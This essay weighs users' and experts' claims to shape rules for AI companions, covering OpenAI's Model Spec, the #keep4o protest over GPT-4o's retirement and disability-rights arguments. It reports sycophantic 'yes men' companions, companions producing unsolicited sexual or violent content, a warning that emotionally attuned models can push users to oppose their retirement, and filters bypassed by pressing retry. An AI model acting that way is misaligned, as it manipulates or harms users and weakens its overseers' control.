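# Users, expert critics and the rules for AI companions: whose judgment should count?

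## AI companions, the rules that govern them and the dispute over GPT-4o

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for a continuing personal relationship, as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not the company intended that use. Companies such as Replika and Character.AI sell chatbots for this purpose. OpenAI sells ChatGPT mainly as a general assistant, but it can fill the same role, and much of the public argument about companions has been about ChatGPT.

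Companion features are the behaviours that keep such a relationship going: warmth, memory of earlier conversations, a stable personality, expressions of affection and, in some products, erotic role-play. Writing rules for them is hard because their benefits and suspected harms tend to have the same cause. A chatbot that remembers last week's quarrel with a sister is more useful to a lonely person than one that forgets it, but it is also harder to give up. Warmth comforts users, but it can become sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter them. Heavy users, who talk to a companion daily or almost daily and consider it important in their lives, often report that these features help them. Expert critics, meaning clinicians, researchers and advocates who judge from professional knowledge rather than their own heavy use, often call the same features harmful, and families have sued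 companies over deaths.

The strength of these features is largely a design choice. Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour and policy at OpenAI, wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that how alive a model feels depends on which examples the company reinforces in training, what tone it prefers and where it sets boundaries. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be warm without seeking an emotional bond. It would not give the model a backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death, because Jang thought these would invite unhealthy dependence. One of the users who replied in the comments, signing as Starling, wrote that adults in relationships with AI are not confused about them, and asked OpenAI to trust its users.

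### Who makes the rules, and in what role

Three layers of rules govern an AI companion. The first is law, which binds the company. A legislature can set an age limit, require a chatbot to disclose that it is software, or forbid some kinds of content. The second is the model specification, a company's written account of how its AI models should behave, which its staff use in training and testing them. The third is the user's settings, which include custom instructions, saved memories and controls for tone. Some heavy users write long instructions to keep a companion's character steady when the company changes the underlying model, or carry those instructions to another service. But users can choose only among behaviours that the specification leaves open, and the company can permit only what the law allows.

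People can take part in making any of these rules in an evidence role, by supplying facts about benefit and harm, or in a decision role, by sharing in the decision itself. A person can easily have one role without the other. A patient who reports a side effect may change a regulator's mind about a drug without having a vote on its licence, while a voter helps to choose a government without knowing any medicine. The argument over companions often fails to distinguish the two roles. A user who reports that a companion helps may also mean that everyone else should leave it alone, and a clinician who reports harm may also mean that clinicians should write the rule. Either inference needs a further premise about who has the right to decide, which often goes unstated.

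### What a companion rule looks like

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) has a short section headed "Respect real-world ties". Under this section, the model should support a user's connection to the wider world, even when the user sees the model as a companion. The model may not take part in any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". It also may not escalate closeness on its own initiative by being overly familiar or flirting first.

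OpenAI attached sample replies that show the line more clearly than the rule does. In one example, a user confesses romantic feelings for the model and asks whether that is okay. In the approved reply, the model treats the closeness as natural and tells the user that it is okay so long as it does not hurt real-life relationships or lead to withdrawal from what matters. In the forbidden reply, the model returns the feeling and claims to see the user as others never could. If a user feels lonely, the model may offer to talk but may not say it wishes it could hold them. If a user wants to stop speaking to all their friends, the model should suggest that the user tell those friends how they feel, rather than agree that people let you down and offer itself as the replacement.

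The rule's rank matters as much as its wording. OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority. Root instructions rank highest, and no one outside the company can override them. System instructions come next, which OpenAI can vary between products, then instructions from developers (the businesses that build on its models), then those from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and even hints in the conversation can override them, so a request for a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. OpenAI wrote that it prefers to place as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic. But it placed "Respect real-world ties" at root, so an adult user can't waive that rule in a custom instruction, however carefully they have thought about it, and neither can a business that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models.

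Part of the rule is also hard to apply. A reviewer can tell from the transcript whether a model flirted first, but the transcript is weaker evidence of whether a relationship undermines someone's desire for human company, because it leaves out most of that person's life. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges the general problem that a model has only the current interaction to go on and rarely has full information about the user's situation. So somebody has to form a view in advance about which relationships have this effect, and train the model on it. OpenAI tests its models for emotional reliance, which it defines, as Search Engine Journal reported, as signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. It consulted more than 170 mental health experts for its work on sensitive conversations, according to its *Addendum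 to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

A year later, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, pointed out that most of the detailed style rules are gone and that style should now follow users' preferences more closely. A new section covers how models should use memories and past conversations, which matters for companions because memory is one of the features in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where OpenAI thinks people need protection.

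The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the red lines and the chain of command essentially unchanged. In a new passage that bears directly on paternalism, OpenAI warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Applied to companions, this seems to leave the decision to a user who has heard the worry about dependence and still wants the relationship, at least where OpenAI has not drawn a firm limit.

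Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with OpenAI's, addressed the same problem in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Under the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone can rely on Claude for a piece of code if they don't want to learn programming, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI mostly writes rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue.

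The endorsement test partly lets users decide, but it relies on the judgment of a hypothetical user who is calmer and better informed than the person typing. Someone has to estimate what that user would say, and the estimate could favour a heavy user or a critic, depending on who makes it. OpenAI's passage on paternalism reads almost as a warning about making this kind of estimate.

Employees of the two companies write these documents. OpenAI says that anyone on its staff can comment or propose a change, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a group from several departments approves the result. The public can also send feedback, and OpenAI credits many changes to it. OpenAI's *updating model spec with teen protections* adds an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which advises on what healthy interaction should look like. Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution, with the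 philosopher Amanda Askell as its main author, and asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. In the terms used above, users and outside experts have an evidence role at these companies but no decision role over the text. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports OpenAI's own account, in which the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and users direct the model's work within them.

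### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, marked the launch with a one-word post, "her", the title of a film in which a man falls in love with an operating system. Users in the #keep4o movement later cited the post in their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) as evidence that the company had sold the model as a companion from the start.

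On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within about two days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. According to the #keep4o movement, Altman then promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

The dispute continued in late September, when users noticed that ChatGPT was passing some of their messages to a different model mid-conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this and described it as a way to strengthen safeguards. The movement maintains that almost any personal language triggered the switch, not only signs of distress. According to the movement, Altman conceded in October that the restrictions had been too tight and said on a livestream later that month that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o.

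On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had brought the model back in August because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It said their feedback had since shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that ChatGPT now offered a choice of base styles and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In the notice, OpenAI did not give attachment or safety as a reason for the retirement.

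The #keep4o movement objected that the 0.1% figure measures GPT-4o's users as a share of everyone who uses ChatGPT, some 800 million people by the movement's estimate, most of whom had free accounts and could not select the model. The objection is fair, because the share among people who could select it must have been higher, though the notice doesn't say how much higher. Even 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000 people, though the number would be smaller if OpenAI was counting only those who open ChatGPT on a given day. The percentage can show that only a minority used GPT-4o, but it doesn't measure how much those users would lose, which was what the protesters were writing about.

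Users had already petitioned OpenAI in August. Now they posted videos of themselves crying and mailed handwritten letters to San Francisco. On 10 February the movement demanded that OpenAI restore access, release the model's text-only weights (the trained numbers that would let others run it) and apologise publicly. It also threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on the date it had announced.

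All of these were product decisions. A model specification covers how a model behaves, and OpenAI has stressed that it does not describe the entire product. It does not cover which models are offered, when one replaces another, or which one answers a given message. For a heavy user, those choices can matter more than any clause about flirting. The new warmth controls were a concession in the user settings, and they could not satisfy someone who saw the companion and the model as the same thing.

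### What the protesters wrote

The most detailed study of the August protest is *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University. Lai collected every public English-language post on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, leaving out advertisements and duplicates, for a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two coders marked each post for ten themes, which could overlap. The table gives the share of posts on which both coders agreed.

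| Theme in Lai | What the coders looked for | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse tool perception | Treating the model as more than a tool and expecting it to understand | 489 | 33.0% |
| Companionship attribution | Treating it as a genuine companion | 334 | 22.5% |
| Parasocial bonding | A one-sided emotional bond | 325 | 21.9% |
| Personal relevance | Feeling validated, confident or understood | 143 | 9.6% |
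| Social isolation mitigation | Less loneliness | 110 | 7.4% |
| Productivity and automation | Faster or easier work | 55 | 3.7% |
| Interpersonal substitution | The model in place of other people | 27 | 1.8% |
| Private life sharing | Confiding personal details | 19 | 1.3% |
| Social life enhancement | A better social life | 2 | 0.1% |
| Over-reliance for decisions | Leaving decisions to the model | 1 | 0.1% |

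Lai concludes that the resistance came from both "instrumental dependency" on a tool that people had built into their work and "relational attachment" to a companion. The counts support attachment much better than dependency. Only 55 posts mention productivity, and the codebook lists parasocial bonding under the instrumental heading even though it defines that theme as emotional. Well over half the posts received none of the ten codes. Expert critics might look first at substitution, the worry that companions replace people. The reported rate of 1.8% is uncertain, because one coder saw substitution in about 2% of posts and the other in about 8%. People campaigning to save a companion also have little reason to say that it has replaced their friends.

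One user wrote in a post about a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai thinks this attitude explains why so few protesters talked of moving to another service. If the companion is the model, users can't take it elsewhere, and their only option is to put pressure on OpenAI.

Lai then asked why private grief had turned into a public campaign. After reading the posts, Lai suspected that lost choice connected the two, and used lists of words and phrases to score each post from 0 to 3 for language about losing choice and to flag talk of rights, consent or user control. Of the posts with any language of lost choice, 27.7% also contained talk of rights, against 14.9% of the others (risk ratio 1.85, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). Language of grief and betrayal had no such clear link to talk of rights. Among posts at the top of the scale, where people wrote that OpenAI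 had "forced" the change on them, 51.6% contained talk of rights. Lai connects this with reactance, people's tendency to resist harder when someone openly takes away a freedom.

The 51.6% figure represents 16 of 31 posts, and Lai calls it suggestive. Lai also tested the hypothesis on the same posts it was drawn from. Lai reports keeping the word lists for coercion and rights separate, but "removed without consent" is an example phrase for coercion and "consent" is one for rights, so this overlap may account for some of the link. The word lists caught only about a tenth of the posts that human coders judged to be about lost choice, which implies that the coders found that complaint in roughly 45% of all posts. The ten most active accounts produced 28.1% of the posts, with one account writing 79, while more than half the accounts posted only once. The study is good evidence that many protesters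 objected to how OpenAI had acted as well as to what they had lost, but it does not sample GPT-4o's users as a whole, let alone companion users in general.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study, found a similar balance of complaints when it sorted 57,419 posts from the movement by theme. Experiences with GPT-4o made up 14.89%, and views of OpenAI's response and trustworthiness about 15.3%. User rights and AI governance, which includes the limits of a provider's power over model changes, accounted for 9.69%. So a good part of the movement's output was testimony offered as evidence, and a smaller part claimed a share in the decision.

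Some researchers read the same testimony as a symptom. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, suggests that the literature on broken attachments supports seeing #keep4o as grief over a replaced model rather than a rational judgement that the new models could do less. It also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety concern. This is a real possibility, but it is an awkward argument to use against any particular user, because it treats their protest as evidence against their judgement, and a person who had simply lost something valuable would protest too. Lai draws the more practical lesson that companies that cultivate companion-like personas should plan for how the relationships end, with archives, optional access to old models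 or ways to carry a companion across to a new one.

### The claim that GPT-4o was an accessibility aid

By February 2026 the #keep4o movement had changed its argument. In its press release, it rejected the description of GPT-4o as sycophantic or emotionally dangerous and called the model an accessibility aid, a "cognitive bridge" that helped neurodivergent and disabled people deal with a world not built for them. On this view, removing GPT-4o was more like taking away assistive equipment than discontinuing a consumer product.

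The movement supported the claim with a survey of 604 people, which it ran with two researchers known by their X handles. Of the respondents, 75% said the model had increased their real-world human connections, and 1% said their social lives had got worse. Among those who used the model for accessibility, 47% said their licensed therapist viewed this use positively, and none reported a negative view. In the same group, 79% found the model harder or impossible to use after OpenAI began routing messages elsewhere, and none said GPT-5.2 met their accessibility needs. The movement also asked for a "safety waiver" that would let users decline the routing.

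The movement's release did not explain how the survey had recruited its respondents. If the organisers found them through the campaign's own channels, the obvious route for such a survey, the sample would lean heavily towards people whom GPT-4o had helped and mostly miss anyone it had harmed or bored, so the percentages would describe only that group. The figure about therapists is also second-hand, since the clinicians themselves did not answer, and the release at one point attributes it to "surveyed users" in general. The movement also compared the improvement in people's "life state" with the effect of antidepressants, based on a statistic showing that one set of answers accounted for 8.4 to 12.1% of the variation in another. That statistic measures how closely answers move together, whereas antidepressant trials measure the difference between patients who take a drug and similar patients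 who do not. A survey of people who already use a model cannot provide that comparison.

The movement similarly cited Lai's study as establishing a "neurological" bereavement, although Lai analysed only posts. It also claimed, based on the study's risk ratio of 1.85, that users who lose their choice are twice as likely to join the resistance, but the ratio compares the wording of posts by people who were already using the campaign's hashtag.

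The accessibility claim may still be true. Hundreds of people reported in some detail that a particular tool let them do things they otherwise could not, and they were in a position to notice. Better recruitment and a comparison group would show how common such cases are and whether another model could serve as well, but would not settle who should decide. Even if every figure in the survey is right, it does not follow that users may oblige a company to keep a model running. Adults may also have a claim to a say over something so close to their daily lives even if the survey is badly wrong. OpenAI listened to its subscribers in August 2025 and changed its later models in response, but it still retired GPT-4o. The unresolved question is whether knowing firsthand what a companion does for them entitles users to a hearing or to a share in the decision.

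## The case for letting users decide

Disabled people have argued for more than half a century that they know things about their own lives that professionals don't, and that they should therefore control those lives. Users who called GPT-4o an accessibility aid were borrowing from this argument. This argument is the best-developed case for letting users of AI companions help make decisions as well as be heard.

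### Self-advocacy and the dignity of risk

The independent living movement began in Berkeley, California, where a group of severely disabled students started to organise their own care in the 1960s. Polio had left one of them, Ed Roberts, paralysed and dependent on an iron lung. California's rehabilitation agency at first refused to fund his studies because its staff thought he could never work, but in 1975 he became its director. Roberts and his friends held that independence means having control, and that someone who can't get dressed without help can still decide when to get up and whom to hire as a helper.

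In the 1970s, British activists supplied a theory to go with this, later known as the social model of disability. On this model, a person may have an impairment, such as legs that don't work, but society disables them by building stairs. This changes who counts as an expert, because patients know better than their doctors which buildings they can't get into, even though the doctors may know more about spinal injuries.

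Some autistic people describe chatbots in much the same terms. In *Two Reasons Why I Use Chatbots*, Bermann gives "I can be myself" as the first reason, says that other people misread and bully those who communicate differently, and blames society for this rather than autism. On this view, a companion is something like a wheelchair ramp. But the social model can also count against companions, because they may let other people avoid making changes that would include disabled people. grunt gallery's *Template letter (Call to Action)*, written for disabled people and artists to send to officials, objects that disabled people often use AI because human support is unavailable or too expensive, and asks that AI not replace interpreters, captioners or support workers.

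Self-advocacy means disabled people speaking and organising for themselves rather than through professionals or relatives. Its best-known slogan is "nothing about us without us", which the American activist James Charlton heard from South African campaigners and used as the title of a 1998 book. Taken literally, the slogan means that disabled people must take part in decisions about them, though others may take part too.

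The claim that people should be free to take risks has a separate source. Perske (1972), in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (the title uses the standard term of the time), concluded that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety" after he toured services for people with intellectual disabilities in Sweden and Denmark. In Stockholm, youth clubs took members to an unfamiliar part of the city and left them to find their own way home. In Örebro, a young man with Down's syndrome ran a punch press that could have crushed his hand, and a foreman taught deaf workers to watch for signs that a lathe was about to break, since they could not hear them. Perske also met Bö and Marie, two disabled workers in love, whose social worker was helping them plan a life together at a time when many institutions kept men and women apart permanently.

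Perske asked for less than the slogan "dignity of risk" might suggest. He wanted disabled people to have a "fair and prudent" share of risk, in line with their abilities, and the risks he admired were ones that other workers and couples already ran. His essay shows that protection has downsides that the protectors can easily miss, but it gives no accident figures, so it can't show that the Scandinavian policy was safe. Garland-Thomson (2022), in *What Du Bois and I Know About Dignity of Risk*, returned to the essay fifty years later to ask for humility in medical predictions about how patients' lives, especially disabled patients' lives, will go.

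This argument only partly fits AI companions. Bö and Marie were entitled to take the ordinary risk of loving someone who might leave. Someone who loves an AI companion risks having a company alter the character overnight. That risk is newer, and nobody has much experience judging how much of it is prudent to take.

### Consultation and supported decisions in the UN Convention

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, adopted in 2006, turned much of this thinking into law. Article 4(3) requires governments to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, through their representative organisations, when making laws and policies that concern them. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, said in its *General comment No. 7* (2018) that governments should start consulting early, give priority to these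 organisations' views, and explain afterwards how they took those views into account. It also recommends giving the organisations seats on standing committees and task forces.

This requires much more than inviting comments, but it doesn't grant a veto, since the public authority normally still makes the decision. The duty falls on governments, so a company that rewrites its model specification has no such duty unless national law creates one. The United States, where OpenAI has its headquarters, has signed the Convention but not ratified it.

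Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, which means the law must recognise them as able to make binding choices about their own lives. *General comment No. 1* (2014), from the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, therefore requires governments to replace substitute decision-making, in which a guardian decides what would be best for the person, with supported decision-making, in which the person decides with help.

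Suppose a woman with an intellectual disability wants to open a bank account and spend part of her wages on weekly trips to the seaside. A guardian, whom a court may have appointed against her wishes, could refuse on the grounds that she would be better off saving the money. With supported decision-making, the bank gives her the terms in plain language, and a friend she chooses goes through them with her and helps her work out what the trips would cost. She then decides, and her signature is as valid as anyone else's. She may still spend the money badly, but the Committee expressly includes "the right to take risks and make mistakes" among the rights to be respected.

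Mental Health Europe's *Implementing Supported Decision Making* (2020) lists Costa Rica, Peru and Colombia among the countries that have changed their laws in this direction. The Committee's demand that guardianship be abolished remains controversial, and governments have read Article 12 in very different ways. But even a government that keeps guardianship for extreme cases could agree to help a person decide before considering deciding for them. By that standard, a company that wonders whether a user would, on reflection, endorse their reliance, a test found in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, should begin by asking the user.

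Support also has to be usable by the person it is meant for. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) draws on accounts from people with cognitive impairments who use AI, some through chatbots with built-in restrictions. One participant started using such a chatbot after a doctor noticed how much time they spent online and talking to AI, and recommended it. Another described a warning that interrupted what they were doing: "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway." The warning may have kept this person safe, but it didn't help them decide what to do.

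Two other parts of the Committee's guidance apply well to companions. One is advance planning, in which people set out what should happen when they may be unable to express their wishes. For example, a user with bipolar disorder could instruct a companion while well to end conversations that run through the night. The other is protection against undue influence. The Committee's signs of this include fear, threats, deception and manipulation in the relationship between a person and their supporter. A user who asks a companion whether they have become too dependent on it is taking advice from a product whose maker may profit from the answer, so someone else should support them in that decision. Rules against manipulative design would also be consistent with Article 12, because they protect the user's choice.

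### The argument in five premises

Applied to AI companions, and joined to an older liberal argument against paternalism, the case for user control runs roughly as follows:

- Premise 1: Heavy users know their own lives, including what a companion does in them, better than outsiders do.
- Premise 2: Users bear most of the cost when a rule about companions is wrong.
- Premise 3: Professionals have often misjudged what disabled people can do and what is good for them.
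- Premise 4: It is an injustice to give someone's word less credit because of who they are.
- Premise 5: A competent adult's own good is not a sufficient reason to restrict that adult's choices.
- Conclusion: Adults should decide for themselves which companion features they use.

The premises about self-knowledge, professional error and credibility all concern whom to believe. A legislator could accept them all, trust users completely, and still think the legislature should decide. These premises establish that users should be heard as a source of evidence, but the case for letting them decide depends on the premises about who bears the consequences of mistakes and about an adult's own good.

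Users can judge some things about themselves more reliably than other things. In *I'm treating it kind of like a diary*, Mullen, Xue and Kudumu (2024) analysed interviews with 18 disabled people who used chatbots. One autistic participant typed unfiltered thoughts into ChatGPT and had it rewrite them diplomatically. That person can easily tell whether the rewritten messages are better received. Another participant called ChatGPT "the only entity" that could understand him, and it is harder for him, or anyone, to know what his life would be like without it. The premise leaves open the factual question of whether heavy users can judge such things accurately.

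Users have good reason to complain about companies' incentives. If a companion contributes to a death, the company may face a lawsuit and bad publicity. If a new restriction takes away something that helped thousands of people a little, most of that loss never reaches a court or a newspaper. A company worried about liability will therefore tend to be too strict about conversations that look dangerous. The need for revenue pushes it the other way, towards features that keep people talking, and neither pressure matches users' interests very closely. But parents, partners and children also bear some of the harm when a companion goes wrong, and bereaved families can bear a great deal.

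Professionals have a long record of error. The Committee notes that denying disabled people legal capacity has deprived many of them of the right to vote, to marry, to raise their children or to refuse treatment. It objects in particular to officials who conclude that a person can't decide because the person's decision seems likely to turn out badly. Critics of companions reason the same way if they treat attachment to a chatbot as proof that someone can't judge it. Past errors about work and marriage are a reason to check clinicians' evidence about companions, and to suspect that any mistake is more likely to be on the side of restriction, but they don't show that the clinicians are wrong.

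The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the premise about credibility its usual name, testimonial injustice, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). It occurs when a listener believes a speaker less than they should because of prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. Her best-known example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which will not believe a black defendant whatever he says. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of companion users. When users object to a platform withdrawing an engagement it had encouraged, people ask why the users were fooled before asking whether they were right. The paper argues that once others have presumed a user incompetent, there is "no clear procedural path" for that user's account to regain legitimacy.

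Some heavy users clearly face prejudice, but Fricker's concept covers only part of the disagreement. A clinician who gives less weight to what attached users say, because of evidence that attachment distorts this kind of judgement, may be mistaken without being prejudiced. It would be prejudice to give less weight only to autistic users, or only to women with AI boyfriends. A fair listener could also say in advance what evidence from a user would change their mind. If no evidence could, the complaint in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* is justified.

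The premise about an adult's own good comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, though people may warn, argue or plead with someone for that person's own good. His main reason was that each person cares most about their own well-being and knows most about their own circumstances, so when the public interferes in a purely personal matter, it will probably do so wrongly. He also thought that people develop by making choices, and that society learns from those who try unusual ways of living. A romance with a chatbot is a fairly good example of what he called an experiment in living.

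Mill allowed exceptions. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Philosophers now call this soft paternalism, which limits a choice that is uninformed or not fully voluntary. Mill rejected hard paternalism, which limits a choice that is both informed and voluntary. A rule that interrupts a user in an acute crisis can be soft paternalism, but a rule that stops a settled, well-informed adult from having an affectionate AI companion solely for that adult's own good is hard paternalism.

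Mill was also less protective of sellers than of buyers. He opposed banning alcohol to keep people sober, but he thought the dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness justified restrictions on them. A follower of Mill could therefore leave adults free to love their AI companions and still forbid companies to design companions that make users feel guilty when they log off.

### What heavy users ask for

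In November 2025, Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 adults who had used an AI companion for between four months and five years (*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, 2026). They recruited unpaid participants from Reddit communities such as r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and r/ILoveMyReplika, with the moderators' approval. Some used companion apps such as Replika, Nomi.AI and Kindroid, and others used general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers treated each person's account of their own life as authoritative, so they assumed the premise about self-knowledge.

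Of the many harms participants named, the most pervasive was unsolicited sexual, violent or otherwise distressing content. One person was using a Nomi companion to work through emotions when it began expressing a sexual fetish. After two or three weeks of trying customer support and every remedy they could find on Reddit, they deleted the companion. Another had lasting nightmares after a companion introduced language about sexual violence. Several worried about dependence, including one who said of their reliance on ChatGPT, "I am not blind." A self-described advocate for AI wanted researchers to treat addiction as a main harm rather than a side issue. Two described companions as "yes men" that gave useful criticism only on request.

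Participants also counted some of the safety measures as harms. One described how ChatGPT's tone changed and a blue badge appeared at the bottom when it switched them to a safety response. They felt stigmatised "just for having a feeling", and said the switch "feels like a punishment". They had filed a complaint against OpenAI under the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main US law against disability discrimination, and said OpenAI had not replied more than a month later. Another participant had run into filters during harmless conversations about female sexual health. A third preferred Google's Gemini, which displayed a fixed legal or medical disclaimer and carried on in the same tone. These objections are largely to how the companies intervene, and a company could address many of them while still intervening.

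Few participants wanted no rules at all. One supported intervention over suicide or paedophilia but not guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI". Several accepted age limits. One suspected that OpenAI's stated concern for companion users was a pretext for cutting costs, and another inferred bad faith because users could get past content filters by pressing "retry" four or five times. Eom and colleagues conclude that the participants rejected both prohibition and deregulation, and wanted interventions that were transparent, proportionate and responsive to complaints.

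Twenty volunteers from enthusiasts' forums can't represent companion users in general, and the sample didn't include people who had quit after serious harm, as the researchers acknowledge. This bias makes the volunteers' support for limits more persuasive, since they have the most to lose from them, but it also makes their objections to safety measures harder to weigh, because people those measures helped might have left the forums or never joined.

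*Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) describes the best-known single case. Anna Hollis, a psychology researcher at Queen's University Belfast, corresponded from May to October 2025 with "Andrea", a middle-aged autistic businesswoman whose Replika companion was called Xander. Andrea described their relationship as her first real friendship in decades. They communicated in writing, which she preferred. She had company during burnout and sensory meltdowns, and she could enjoy a sense of touch and presence without the overload that physical contact caused.

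Then a Replika update changed Xander's way of speaking, gender, memory and relationship status, and a later reset kept only the name. Andrea kept paying for her subscriptions and could not bring herself to delete what was left. She tried ChatGPT, Nomi and Gemini, but none restored the bond. She told Hollis that she tried not to cry in front of her husband. Hollis describes this as a form of disenfranchised grief, meaning grief for a loss that others don't recognise as worth mourning. She also draws on Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, in which people struggle to make an experience understood because their society has no shared concept for it.

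One case can't establish how common such grief is, and Hollis says she had little means of checking what Andrea told her about the relationship or even about herself. Still, the case shows that a loss can be severe without fitting any category in a company's support system. Hollis therefore proposes that companies give users notice, perhaps 30 days, before substantially changing a companion's personality. She also proposes that they let users stay on an older version, export the record of the relationship and find grief support when a companion ends.

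People in both studies mostly ask for warning, continuity, an explanation and somewhere to appeal, and very little of this amounts to writing the rules themselves. They object to the company's unchecked power at least as much as to the content of the rules. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which used some of the same Reddit communities for its forum posts, survey and interviews, likewise found that participants experienced platform changes as more disruptive than pressure from friends or public opinion. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends that the law require a way to report harmful responses, deadlines for answering, and human review of the most serious complaints. A user who wants a companion back and a parent who wants one shut down could both use such a procedure.

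### Defaults, minors and the duty to supply

Perske's and Mill's arguments both concern risks that people choose for themselves, so they don't cover defaults, which apply to people who have chosen nothing. If a general assistant flirts unless told otherwise, a lonely newcomer gets a flirtatious companion without having considered the risk. An experienced user's right to turn flirting on doesn't entitle them to have it on by default for everyone.

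The same reasoning counts against a rule that no adult can lift, such as OpenAI's "Respect real-world ties". Mill would want to know whom the rule protects when a well-informed adult wants to waive it. A cautious default that adults can change fairly easily satisfies both concerns. But if the setting is so deep in a menu that hardly anyone finds it, the default is in practice a ban.

The argument's own premises exclude minors. Mill limited his principle to adults. Under Article 7 of the United Nations Convention, a disabled child's best interests are a primary consideration, and the child's own views get weight according to age and maturity. The Committee rejects "best interests" as a standard for adults but not for children. A 15-year-old therefore has a right to be heard about companions, but not an adult's right to take the risk. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues said that adults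 can recognise when a conversation is becoming inappropriate and steer away, while children don't know what they are looking at.

Treating adults as adults requires a way to tell which users are adults. One participant in the same study supported age limits but objected to giving a name and birth date to an outside verification company. Another, who worked with teenagers, expected them to get round any check. Adults who want more freedom with companions will probably have to give up some privacy, and a few children will get through anyway.

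Mill's principle limits what a government may forbid, but it doesn't require a company to build a companion or keep an old model running. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow mature content for verified adults, then abandoned the plan in March 2026. According to Lee and colleagues, this was partly because of concern about attachment and about companies' power over intimate conversations. Users who disagreed with the decision lost an option, but nobody had banned them from anything.

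Disability law can close some of this gap. Under the Convention, refusing a reasonable accommodation is a form of discrimination, and an accommodation is reasonable if a disabled person needs it and it doesn't impose a "disproportionate or undue burden". This is why the #keep4o movement cares so much about whether GPT-4o was an accessibility aid. If it was, its users could argue that they were entitled to an accommodation. They would still have to show that newer models could not meet the same need, and OpenAI could answer that maintaining an old model for a small group costs too much. A stable personality setting, or notice before a change, would be much easier to defend as reasonable than a permanent right to one model.

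### Heavy users who are not disabled

Many heavy users have no disability, and only parts of the argument apply to them. Mill's principle covers every competent adult. Article 12 also does so indirectly. Under it, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, which presupposes that others already have the right to make their own mistakes. A non-disabled adult therefore has the same claim to choose a companion as a disabled adult. But non-disabled adults lack the claim to accommodation, the priority in consultation under Article 4(3), and the particular history of professional misjudgement that puts the burden of proof on the expert.

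Credibility is less clear-cut. People mock companion users as a group. One woman in the Eom study received death and rape threats after posting a screenshot of her companion, and a participant who was a therapist said their own support group had called them "double-crazy". Some communities Lee and colleagues worked with disliked even the word "user" because they felt it belittled their relationships. If listeners dismiss companion users' reports because they hold the group in contempt, Fricker's idea seems to apply whether or not the speaker is disabled.

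There is a little evidence on whether disabled users gain more than others. Duchesne and Xu (2025), in *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, analysed 645 responses to a survey about GPT-4o and its accessibility. Respondents rated their functioning and well-being from 1 to 10, both before they used the model and when they had stable access to it. Among current users, those with a disability or health condition reported an average rise of 4.1 points, compared with 3.1 for those without one. Taken at face value, these results suggest that disabled people benefited more, but that the model was more than an accessibility aid, since the others benefited about three-quarters as much.

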